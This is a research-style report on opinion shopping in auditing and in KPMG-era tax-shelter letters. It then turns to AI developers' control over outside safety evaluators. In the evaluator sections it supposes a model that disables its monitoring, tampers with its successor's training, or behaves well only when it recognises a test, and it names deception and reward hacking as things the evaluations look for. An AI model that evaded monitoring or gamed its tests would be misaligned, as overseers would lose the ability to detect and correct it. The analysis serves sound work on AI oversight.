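Desai and colleagues also report that shopping was more common in moves to firms outside the Big Four. This is plausible and matches the internal-control results, but their evidence for the contrast is shaky. They describe the estimate for moves to the Big Four as statistically significant, but the test statistic they report is −0.22, which is much too small to be significant.

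*Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these studies of distressed companies. It covers 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies with a loss or a negative cash flow from operations. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, 57% of them shopped. Of these, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. Shopping declined sharply between 2004 and 2006, just after the new regulator started work, and then returned to its earlier level.

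The study counts a company as a shopper if its choice to keep or switch auditors was the better one according to the model, so the 57% figure does not mean that most managers of troubled companies set out to find a lenient auditor. With only two choices, a company that never thought about its opinion would often make the better one by accident. Most companies keep their auditors out of habit or to avoid the trouble of changing, and the method counts many of them as shoppers. The number of companies that switched for a better opinion is certainly much smaller.

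### Leaving an auditor who raises false alarms

In 2009 the online retailer Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton, and soon afterwards replaced Grant Thornton with KPMG. Investors worried that it was shopping for an opinion. But nobody can tell from such switches whether a company is escaping a justified warning or an unjustified one. If its old auditor raises too many false alarms, a company that leaves may get a more accurate and more favourable opinion. Choi and colleagues call this "switching for a different view" and contrast it with switching to an auditor who will yield to pressure.

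Low false-alarm rates do not settle which kind of switch took place. Suppose that 20 of 100 troubled companies will fail within a year and 80 will survive, and that they can choose among three auditors:

| Auditor | False alarms among the 80 survivors | Missed failures among the 20 that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24 | 4 |
| Lenient | 8 | 12 |
| Better informed | 8 | 4 |

A company that leaves the strict auditor for either of the other two moves to one that raises fewer false alarms. The only way to tell whether the new auditor is better or just more lenient is to look at how many failures it misses.

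The best evidence for the innocent reading comes from companies that moved between offices of the same accounting firm. In *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, Chen, Francis and Hou (2017) found, using American data from 2000 to 2017, that such moves helped companies avoid going-concern opinions. The companies that succeeded tended to choose offices with few false alarms, though companies seeking leniency could make the same choice, as the table shows. But success was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, which are the most likely to receive false alarms. The successful companies also had higher-quality accounts after the move than the unsuccessful ones. Chen, Francis and Hou conclude that the successful companies were mainly looking for better information.

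*Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, an earlier version of the research, found a stronger effect for moves to larger offices and to offices that specialised in the client's industry. In Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, Yu Hou gives the example of a financial company in Alberta that chose auditors in Toronto, the centre of Canadian finance. Hou adds that a company must announce a change of accounting firm but can change offices "under the radar", and thinks that regulators should require disclosure of both. A company with an innocent reason to move may prefer to change offices rather than firms, because investors tend to assume the worst when they learn of a new auditor.

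Ettredge and colleagues (2011), whose study Newton and colleagues discuss, found that companies with adverse internal-control opinions often dismissed their auditors and hired higher-quality ones. On average, these companies seemed to want to fix their reporting, or at least to show investors that they were fixing it. A minority may still have moved to lower-quality auditors.

The evidence against clients is much stronger when they move between accounting firms. Among the 142 companies in Chung and colleagues' data that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. The excess clean opinions were concentrated among shoppers that had switched auditors. Those companies also had to correct their accounts more often later, whereas shoppers that had stayed with their auditors were no more likely to do so than companies that had not shopped.

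This difference makes sense if new auditors are easier to pressure. An auditor spends time and money getting to know a new client, and recovers that investment only if the client stays for some years. Losing the client early may also hurt the auditor's reputation. A long-standing auditor has already recovered much of its investment, so it has less to lose by disagreeing with the client. An AI evaluator that has just built secure systems and hired staff for one developer could be easier to pressure for the same reasons as a new auditor.

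Choi and colleagues had tested the same idea five years earlier, on 30,333 company-years that included 2,524 changes of auditor. Choi and Chung worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. Companies that had switched to get a better opinion paid higher fees than others, corrected their accounts more often, and reported profits that depended more on managers' own estimates. They may have been paying the new auditor for compliance, since a client that leaves only because it holds a different view has no reason to pay extra. But the fees are the weakest part of this evidence, because an auditor may also charge more for a risky client that needs extra work.

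Evidence from China suggests that companies can shop for audit opinions by changing partners within the same accounting firm, even though the firm's reputation is at stake either way. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) studied changes of the partner in charge of an audit, whom Chinese firms name publicly. Companies succeeded in getting better opinions through such changes, especially companies that were important to the firm's income. The successful companies had lower-quality accounts, and their new partners had a record of giving more clean opinions than the partners they replaced. Shopping was less likely to succeed at firms organised as partnerships than at those organised as corporations, perhaps because partners have more of their own money at risk.

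Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies in Spain could improve their opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing audit partners. Findings about the size of the problem, or about whether clients are innocent, may therefore not hold for other countries or other kinds of switch. The American office moves look mostly innocent, but the Chinese partner changes and many of the American switches between firms do not.

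An AI developer that leaves a strict evaluator can also say it left because the evaluator raised false alarms, but outsiders have no record comparable to a list of bankruptcies to check that claim against.

### Limits of a method that relies on predicted opinions

Nearly all of this research uses Lennox's method, so a flaw in the method would affect most of the results. The most serious flaw concerns the previous year's opinion. In Lennox's American estimates, switching auditors helps every company whose last opinion was unfavourable and hurts every other company. The 142 dismissals he attributes to shopping are therefore simply the dismissals by companies with an unfavourable opinion the year before.

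Such companies may well dismiss their auditors to get a better opinion. But managers might also do it out of anger, or because the argument over the last report has ruined the working relationship. The last step of the test cannot distinguish these motives because it does not allow for the previous opinion itself being a reason for dismissal. It would find "shopping" even if all these managers had acted from resentment, without considering what the next auditor would write.

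The same problem is clear in the work of Desai and colleagues, who ran their final test twice, first with the predicted gain from switching and then with whether the company had received a warning the year before. The two versions fit the data equally well and gave the same test statistic, 8.45, with opposite signs. They matched because everything else that goes into the predicted gain was already in the equation, so the prediction added only last year's warning. The test therefore shows that warned companies change auditors more often, but not why they do.

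The first step of the method gives better evidence that switching works. Warned companies that switched auditors received fewer new warnings than apparently similar companies that stayed. Desai and colleagues think lenient auditors are the most likely explanation, since changing auditors doesn't improve a company's finances. But a company's prospects could instead affect whether it switches. An auditor that fears lawsuits may accept a warned client only if it seems to be recovering, and managers know things about the coming year that don't appear in last year's accounts. In that case, the companies that switched would have received better opinions from their old auditors too.

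Selection of this kind might also explain some of the missed failures, because a company that seemed to be recovering and then collapsed would have had a clean opinion. It does not easily explain why companies that switched had to correct their accounts more often, since a company that is really recovering has less reason to misstate its profits.

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao also tested for opinion shopping, without using predicted opinions, in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* They collected changes in the estimates that go into a company's accounts. A company might decide, for example, that its machines will last ten years instead of seven, which lowers its yearly costs and raises its profit. Discretionary changes that raised profits became larger and more frequent after companies switched auditors. Companies that made them after a switch were also more likely to correct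 their accounts later. A new auditor may sometimes accept a new estimate because it is more accurate, but that would not explain the later corrections.

The studies are good evidence that some companies get milder treatment by changing auditors, and weaker evidence that they change auditors for that purpose. Nobody can say very precisely how many do. Lennox's 17% is a share of dismissals, which were rare, so it amounts to less than 1% of the company-years he studied.

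Researchers could not repeat this work on AI developers today. The method needs thousands of choices of auditor and a standard opinion that is either favourable or not. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their assessors write very different kinds of reports. Evidence of shopping would have to come from records of which assessors a developer approached, what those assessors told the developer and whom the developer then hired.

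Companies seem to shop for other kinds of advice as well, such as consultants' advice on executives' pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* (Goh and Gupta, 2010) studied the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2008. Executives received bigger salary rises in the year their company switched its main consultant, even compared with executives at similar companies. Their pay also became less risky, with more of it in bonuses and less in shares. Companies that added consultants but kept their main one did not give bigger rises. The new consultants may have recommended the higher pay, or boards that had already decided on it may have looked for a consultant who would agree.

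## How did tax-shelter opinion letters become a product, and what stopped them?

In the late 1990s, wealthy Americans who wanted to avoid tax on a large gain could buy a ready-made scheme that came with a favourable professional opinion, often two. The accounting firm that sold the scheme wrote one opinion and arranged for a law firm to write the other, so buyers did not have to shop for a lenient adviser themselves.

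The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) describes this trade in detail. The subcommittee's minority staff drew on subpoenaed emails and memos, so the report includes what the sellers told one another as well as what they told clients. It focuses on four tax shelters (transactions with little purpose except to reduce tax) that the accounting firm KPMG sold to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001.

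### Why buyers wanted an opinion

A more-likely-than-not opinion is a tax adviser's written view that a tax position has a better than even chance of being upheld if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenges it. Taxpayers wanted these opinions mainly for protection against penalties. A taxpayer whose shelter failed had to pay the tax with interest, and usually a penalty of 20% of the unpaid amount, or 40% in the worst cases. But taxpayers who had relied on professional advice in good faith could avoid the penalty.

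Suppose someone has a gain of $20 million, taxed at 20%, and pays $1.4 million for a shelter that cancels it. If the shelter works, the buyer saves $4 million in tax and is $2.6 million better off. If the IRS finds the shelter and disallows it, the buyer has lost the $1.4 million and still owes the tax. Leaving interest aside, the buyer comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of failure is below 65%. If failure also brings a 40% penalty, that chance must be below 46%. By protecting the buyer from the penalty, the opinion in this example made shelters with a 46% to 65% chance of failure worth buying. The law required good faith, but the IRS could not easily show what a buyer had really believed.

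KPMG's sales staff used this argument. When selling SC2, a charitable-donation scheme that was one of the four shelters, they were instructed to tell worried clients that the opinion letters "should get you out of any penalties". The instructions added that the IRS might call KPMG's own letter biased because KPMG was promoting the scheme. To guard against that, a New York law firm would supply a second letter for $25,000 to $40,000. Insurers also offered to cover the tax and penalties if SC2 failed, and at least half a dozen buyers took out a policy.

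### How BLIPS produced a loss

KPMG's best-selling shelter of the four was the Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, or BLIPS. For a client with $20 million of income to shelter, it worked roughly like this:

1. The client sets up a company and puts $1.4 million into it.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million for seven years at about 16% interest, twice the market rate. In exchange for the excessive interest, the bank hands over another $20 million at the start, called the loan premium. The company now holds $70 million of the bank's money.
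3. The company forms a partnership with affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm run by two former KPMG tax partners. It puts all its cash into the partnership, which takes over the debt.
4. The partnership makes a few small currency trades. The bank controls how it invests the rest, and can end the loan if the collateral falls below 101% of the debt.
5. After two to six months the client's company leaves, and the partnership repays the bank in full.

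On the tax return, the client claimed to have invested $21.4 million in the partnership (the $1.4 million plus the loan premium) and to have got almost none of it back. That calculation ignored the partnership's duty to repay the premium, which it had also taken over from the client. The client had lost little more than the fees, but reported a loss large enough to offset the whole $20 million of income.

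American courts disallow losses from transactions that lack economic substance, meaning a realistic prospect of some gain apart from the tax saving. The legal case for BLIPS therefore depended on whether a client could reasonably hope to make money from the currency trades.

### How KPMG overcame its own reviewers

KPMG's policy was to sell only products that its technical experts thought more likely than not to survive a challenge. Almost a dozen of them met in February 1999 to discuss the BLIPS shelter, and most left thinking it would not go ahead, according to Mark Watson, its technical reviewer. But the head of the tax practice had already complained that another month was too long to wait for approval. Two senior partners concluded after two weeks that the economic substance problem was solved, and in April Watson said he was comfortable with the issues assigned to him.

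He changed his mind after a meeting with Presidio in early May. He had learned that the chance of a profit was remote, that the bank could veto investments, and that it seemed to want its money back within about 60 days. A second reviewer, Steven Rosenthal, could not reach a more-likely-than-not opinion on who the borrower really was. Larry DeLap, whose department had to give final approval, wrote that KPMG should not approve a product its top technical partner opposed. The head of the tax practice replied that he was "amazed" by the late objection.

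The head of KPMG's technical office asked Watson and Rosenthal to draft extra statements of fact that, if true, would support the opinion. He also asked his colleagues whether they were "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation" and recommended charging "a lot of money". Watson answered that he would prefer to have nothing to do with BLIPS but could "reluctantly live with" the opinion if the statements were added, so KPMG did not need to find a milder reviewer.

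DeLap did not think that was enough, and the head of the tax practice told him to speak to Watson again. DeLap told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Watson then gave clear support by telephone. Watson did not remember the call. DeLap approved BLIPS on May 19, and two months later Watson calculated that the currency trades would have to earn 240% a year for a client to break even.

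### Facts written to fit the opinion

KPMG's standard BLIPS letter said that the client had "independently reviewed the economics" of the investment and believed there was a reasonable opportunity to profit from it. KPMG wrote this statement, apparently without asking any client, and required each client to sign it. Joseph Jacoboni, who bought an earlier shelter called FLIP, says in a lawsuit that he refused to sign such a statement for nearly two months because he did not understand the transaction. He gave in as the deadline for his tax return approached.

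A lawyer can reason correctly from assumed facts and still reach a useless conclusion if those facts are false. A loss may well be deductible if the client has a real prospect of profit, but that does not help a client who has none. Treasury regulations already required that advice not rest on facts the taxpayer knew, or had reason to know, were unlikely to be true. By February 2000, at least 66 BLIPS deals had closed, and all had ended and produced their tax losses by the end of 1999. The head of KPMG's technical office questioned whether the firm could keep relying on clients' statements in future deals, though he thought it could still issue the letters for the existing ones.

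KPMG asked Deutsche Bank to confirm that the loan was consistent with industry standards, and the bank refused. KPMG asked twice more, then settled for a statement that the loan met the bank's own standards.

### A second opinion, arranged by the seller

The second BLIPS letter came from Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, a large law firm. Raymond Ruble, the partner responsible, had written in 1997 that his firm would work with KPMG to develop and market tax products and share the fees. Before issuing their BLIPS opinions, the two firms exchanged drafts and compared them side by side so that each opinion would cover everything in the other. The letters had many nearly identical paragraphs and relied on the same assumed facts, so the second added little evidence to the first.

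KPMG sent clients to the law firm, or collected the letter and delivered it. Some clients apparently never spoke to a lawyer there. Clients typically paid Presidio a single fee for the whole package, 7% of the tax loss, and Presidio divided it up. On a $20 million loss, the fee was $1.4 million, of which about $250,000 went to KPMG, the same to the bank, and $550,000 to management fees. Another email suggests that Sidley received 0.3% of the loss, or $60,000 in this example, and its usual minimum was $50,000. For FLIP, the law firm earned its fee whenever a salesperson used its name to sell the scheme, according to a 1997 KPMG email. The firm would then have been paid for its willingness to approve the scheme, even if a client never asked for the letter.

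| | BLIPS |
|---|---|
| Buyers | 186 |
| Losses claimed | $4.4 billion |
| Tax lost on 169 of the 186 | $1.4 billion |
| KPMG's fees, by its own count | $53 million |

The subcommittee also saw documents that put KPMG's fees closer to $80 million, but $53 million is about what its 1.25% share of the claimed losses would bring. Sidley's work extended beyond KPMG's shelters, and the IRS alleged that the firm had written about 600 letters on at least 13 products. The letters hardly differed from one client to the next. If each had earned $50,000, the total would be $30 million.

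Other firms worked the same way. According to TaxProf Blog's summary of a 2005 report by the same subcommittee, the law firm Locke, Liddell & Sapp received $50,000 for each of 70 transactions in a shelter sold by Ernst & Young. The firm wrote in its opinions that the tax treatment "should" succeed, a stronger assurance than "more likely than not". Yet Ernst & Young's own lawyers criticised the opinions harshly, and one investor's lawyer called the scheme a classic sham.

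The letters influenced parties besides the buyers. HVB, a German bank that lent money for BLIPS, cited KPMG's opinion when it assessed its own risk. Two pension funds that took part in SC2 told the subcommittee that they had assumed the scheme was lawful because of KPMG's reputation.

### Shopping by the seller

A company that shops for an audit opinion has to look for a lenient auditor, and may spend money without finding one. A tax-shelter promoter had to find a lenient law firm only once, and could then sell its opinion hundreds of times. The promoter had a strong incentive to choose an agreeable firm, because it had little to sell without a favourable letter. Although the buyers paid for the letters, the law firm depended on the promoter for a stream of fees, which it could lose if it became strict.

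It is also less clear who was deceived than in audit opinion shopping, where the client misleads investors. Some shelter buyers probably understood that they were buying protection against the IRS, while others thought they were getting real advice. More than a dozen buyers later sued KPMG.

Ordinary opinion shopping happened too. According to an internal Ernst & Young email from 2000, a client contacted Ruble about an opinion letter for a deal whose risks worried Ernst & Young. Ruble said his firm stood by the deal and would issue the same letter as before. He also apparently steered the client towards KPMG and another promoter. The subcommittee could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it said the email raised concerns about shopping for opinion letters.

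### KPMG's defence

KPMG (2003) told the Senate that its strategies were complicated but consistent with the law at the time, and that no court had found otherwise. It added that in some cases the IRS had let taxpayers keep part of the benefit. It said that its clients were sophisticated and typically had their own lawyers and accountants, and that it had warned them the law was unsettled. KPMG also said that the emails recorded a rigorous review, and that partners could be expected to argue about an opinion that gave a strategy only a better than even chance of being upheld.

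That last point is partly fair, since a firm in which nobody objected to a 51% opinion would be more worrying than one with heated debates. But the debate over BLIPS was partly about facts, and KPMG kept saying that its clients believed they would profit after its own reviewer had been told that the chance of profit was remote. Its argument about the courts also became weaker in 2009, when a federal appeals court agreed in *Klamath v. United States* that BLIPS deals bought by two Texas lawyers had no economic substance.

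### Naming shelters and making sellers disclose them

American law had long required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS, but the penalties were small. In 1998 a KPMG partner assumed that OPIS, the predecessor of BLIPS, was a tax shelter under this law but still advised against registering it. He wrote that an average sale earned $360,000 and the maximum penalty was $31,000. Competitors were not registering their shelters either. KPMG took the advice, and as of 2003 it had not registered any product.

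The IRS hurt sales much more when it began publishing notices that named particular schemes as "listed transactions". The notices warned buyers to expect an audit and, under later rules, required both buyers and promoters to disclose the schemes. After the IRS listed BLIPS in September 2000, KPMG stopped selling it and HVB decided to cancel its unused credit for it.

The best evidence that listing worked is a draft business plan from the KPMG group responsible for BLIPS. The group had hoped to earn $38 million in fiscal 2001 but had brought in only $16 million after ten accounting periods, and it blamed the shortfall mainly on the notice. The plan was internal, so the group had no obvious reason to flatter the IRS. But a seller that lost one product to a notice could design another. KPMG had already replaced FLIP with OPIS and OPIS with BLIPS, and the same plan forecast $27 million the following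 year from six products, approved or awaiting approval, including one for which the group had "almost finalized the rationale" for not registering.

The IRS also gave taxpayers a way to avoid penalties without buying an opinion letter. Under a programme announced in December 2001, they could have penalties waived if they disclosed their shelters and named the promoters. Eighty disclosures named Sidley, which had written opinion letters for its clients.

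In 2004 Congress changed the penalties used in the OPIS memo's calculation. A promoter who failed to disclose a listed transaction now faced a penalty of $200,000 or half its income from the transaction, whichever was larger. If the failure was intentional, the half rose to three-quarters, so the penalty on a $360,000 fee would be $270,000.

### Prosecutions and settlements

The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) reports that KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in August 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million. The settlement was more than three times the $124 million KPMG said it had earned from the four shelters in the Senate report, though it was not limited to those shelters. The government deferred prosecution of the firm on a single count of conspiracy. Compliance Week's *Cutting Deals: KPMG and Deferred Prosecution Agreements* reports that KPMG accepted an outside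 monitor and higher standards for its tax business. Prosecutors may have hesitated to go further because a conviction could have destroyed one of only four large accounting firms.

KPMG kept to the agreement, and a judge dropped the charge in January 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. Sixteen former partners and two other people still faced trial. The Department of Justice had accused the defendants of creating at least $11 billion in false losses and helping clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax.

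Most of these cases collapsed when a judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. In December 2008 a jury convicted Ruble and the two founders of Presidio, and acquitted a former KPMG partner. Sidley had paid the IRS $39.4 million the year before, and another prominent writer of shelter opinions, the law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist, had closed. The authorities had punished firms heavily, but an individual partner who signed doubtful opinions was still unlikely to go to prison. It is hard to say how much this deterred others.

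### When a client may rely on an opinion

Courts could make the letters less valuable by refusing to accept them as a defence. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court required that the adviser be competent, that the client give the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the client actually rely on the advice in good faith. A signed form letter with invented facts might fail the second requirement, and a buyer who wanted only protection from penalties would fail the third.

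Professional advice protected some clients from penalties but not others. The two Texas lawyers in *Klamath* lost their BLIPS deductions but paid no penalty, because the courts accepted that they had sought advice from qualified lawyers and accountants and relied on it in good faith. In *Stobie Creek v. United States* (2010), another appeals court upheld penalties on a family that had used a similar shelter. The family knew that its lawyers had a financial interest in the scheme, so relying on them was unreasonable.

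Judging each client's state of mind is slow, and future buyers learn little from it about whether a letter will protect them. In the 2004 law, Congress tried a more general rule for listed transactions and others designed mainly to avoid tax. Under that rule, an opinion gives no protection if its author helped to organise, promote or sell the transaction, was paid by a promoter, or charged a fee that depended on the tax benefits surviving. An opinion also gives no protection if it rests on unreasonable assumptions, relies unreasonably on someone else's statements, or leaves out relevant facts.

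Both BLIPS letters would have failed under the rule, because KPMG sold the scheme, Sidley was paid from the promoters' common fee, and both letters relied on the same doubtful statement about profit. The rule also shifts the risk to the buyer, who can no longer claim not to have known about a conflict. But it excludes only advisers with a stake in the transaction, so a client can still ask five independent lawyers and keep the most favourable answer. An AI developer that wants an opinion on its legal duties can do the same.

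In 2010, Congress went further by penalising transactions without economic substance even when the taxpayer had relied on a professional opinion. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. This removes the reason to shop for a protective letter, but it also penalises some people who honestly followed bad advice. The IRS seemed uneasy about that, and until 2022 it required a senior official to approve each use of the penalty.

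### The Treasury's rules for opinion writers

The Treasury regulated the letters directly through Circular 230, its rules for professionals who practise before the IRS. From June 2005, anyone writing certain kinds of tax opinion had to establish the relevant facts, avoid unreasonable assumptions, apply the law to those facts and consider every significant tax issue. If the opinion was meant for marketing, they had to disclose that in the letter and advise readers to consult an independent adviser.

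The rules covered so much ordinary advice that lawyers looked for a way around them. The Treasury had exempted much written advice from the detailed requirements if it carried a notice that the client could not use it to avoid penalties. Lawyers began to put this notice at the foot of almost every email, including those unrelated to tax, and readers soon learned to ignore it.

In June 2014 the Treasury concluded that the detailed rules were burdensome and did little to protect taxpayers, and replaced them with a shorter standard. The new standard no longer dictates the form of every opinion, but it keeps the requirements that would have caught the BLIPS letters. Advisers must still base written advice on reasonable assumptions, make reasonable efforts to find the facts, and disregard the chance that the IRS will never audit the return.

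### What the tax bar did

Lawyers had helped build the tax-shelter industry. Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers* (2006) describes established lawyers leaving their firms for better-paid work designing and marketing shelters at accounting firms. Many who stayed at law firms avoided designing shelters but were eager to write opinions for them.

The tax sections of the American Bar Association and the New York State Bar Association nevertheless called for more disclosure and stronger penalties from the late 1990s, although their members might have been expected to defend a profitable business. One reason was that widespread shelters threatened the tax system in which they worked. They may also have acted out of self-interest, since accounting firms were taking their colleagues and clients, and a careful lawyer who advised against a shelter could lose the client to a less careful one. Strict rules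 protected careful lawyers from this competition. The sections' support made reform easier to pass and harder to dismiss as the work of officials who did not understand practice, but their colleagues continued to sign opinion letters in the meantime.

### Which measure ended the trade?

KPMG told the Senate in November 2003 that it no longer sold aggressive strategies designed for many clients, and that in 2002 it had abolished two of the groups responsible. At the same hearings, the IRS commissioner, Mark Everson, noted similar statements from Ernst & Young and PwC and claimed credit for his agency, according to Accounting Today's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*. If these statements were true, the largest firms had begun to retreat before the 2004 law, the detailed Circular 230 rules and the KPMG prosecution, so those measures cannot have started the retreat, though they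 could have kept the firms from returning.

That leaves the IRS notices as the best-supported cause, though several other things happened at about the same time. The stock-market boom, which KPMG said had created the demand for tax shelters, ended, so fewer people had huge gains to protect from tax. Enron's collapse and the failure of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed accounting firms how badly a scandal could damage them. Clients were suing, and senators were issuing subpoenas. The subcommittee doubted that the retreat had gone very far, because in 2003 KPMG still had more than 500 tax products intended for multiple clients, though many of those may have been harmless.

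A quiet market after the 2014 repeal of the detailed Circular 230 rules would not show that the rules had been useless, because the disclosure penalties, the rule on conflicted advisers and the 2010 penalty all stayed in force. Shelters also continued after the repeal. In December 2016 the IRS listed a scheme in which investors bought shares in a piece of land, gave up the right to develop it, and deducted several times what they had paid. Its promoters depended on a different profession for their favourable conclusion, since they needed an appraiser who would put a high enough value on the land.

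## How much control do leading AI developers have over their outside evaluators?

The promoters of tax shelters picked the law firm, supplied it with facts and saw a draft of its opinion. AI developers have much the same powers over their outside evaluators. But the best-known evaluators have negotiated some limits, and in the autumn of 2026 several published their terms. The most detailed account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, sets out the conditions of a six-week assessment due to begin in early December.

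### Six weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI chose Transluce as one of four assessors for the first phase of its programme. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the others are Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds, but a developer could use them to keep out the toughest researcher on a team. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI turns down, but has made no specific promise about rejected staff.

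In the assessment, Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). A favourable report would therefore provide no evidence on whether, for example, the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Transluce will get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). It can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe enough. It may run some of its own tests. It has to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. When Transluce reports a refusal, readers don't learn what the missing evidence would have shown, but they can give less weight to any conclusion that depends on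 it.

Transluce says the access under OpenAI's programme is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but calls the four assessors credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under a White House accord on AI, and does not mention Altman's pledge.

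Apollo Research has a longer assignment at OpenAI, covering training, testing and the use of models inside the company. But Apollo said on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users. It had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers at least know about the problem. Still, most developers would prefer an inconclusive report to a clear finding of danger.

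Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI reviews the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee will also receive the complete findings, so managers cannot hide an unwelcome result from the people who oversee them. Under the agreed procedure, no one outside OpenAI and its foundation has the power to settle a dispute.

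A stricter restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but would have to leave the finding out of its public report. The contract therefore requires selective disclosure for the models that outsiders know least about.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Auditors who hope a client will reappoint them are in a similar position, although Transluce has no fee to lose.

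### When evaluators get to see a model

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

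Suppose a model tries to disable its own monitoring halfway through training. The developer notices and trains it to stop, but the model learns to behave well only when it seems to be under test. An outside team that arrives in the last week might find nothing wrong, whereas one with access to earlier versions could see when the behaviour began and what happened to it. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, recommended comparing versions in this way in an interview with TechCrunch, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026). In the same report, Alexander Meinke of Apollo says that companies should be able to answer whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. At present, he says, the public has to trust them to check and to report the answer honestly.

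In early 2026, METR tried a schedule that did not depend on any company's next launch, so no participant could wait for a model that it expected to do well. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Each provided its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, for an assessment from February 16 to March 16. METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

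Google's participation is notable because, as of that January, its AI division often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. This time, the public knows who did the work and when. But all four companies volunteered, and any of them could decline the next round.

### Who pays

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR likewise took no payment from Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

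Refusing a fee removes the most obvious reason to please a client, but someone else then has to pay for the work. METR's study ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on model performance, computing, staffing and the use of AI across the company.

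Anthropic pays Accenture and wants Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to test models and their safeguards and to look for signs of misaligned behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. If Anthropic spread its promised $1 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $200 million a year, about twice the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute. That could make evaluation much more thorough, but it would also give Anthropic a lot of influence over which evaluators grow.

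Under Anthropic's published test of independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it would easily survive losing this contract. The people at Faculty who do the work might depend on it more, just as an audit partner can depend on a client that hardly matters to the whole firm. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

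A small non-profit that refuses fees passes the financial part of Anthropic's test more easily, but can have trouble with the operational part. METR's six embedded staff work at Anthropic on equipment the company provided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose no income, but it could not do the same work anywhere else.

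### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

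The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer could take its trade secrets to a rival. One proposal would have had the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

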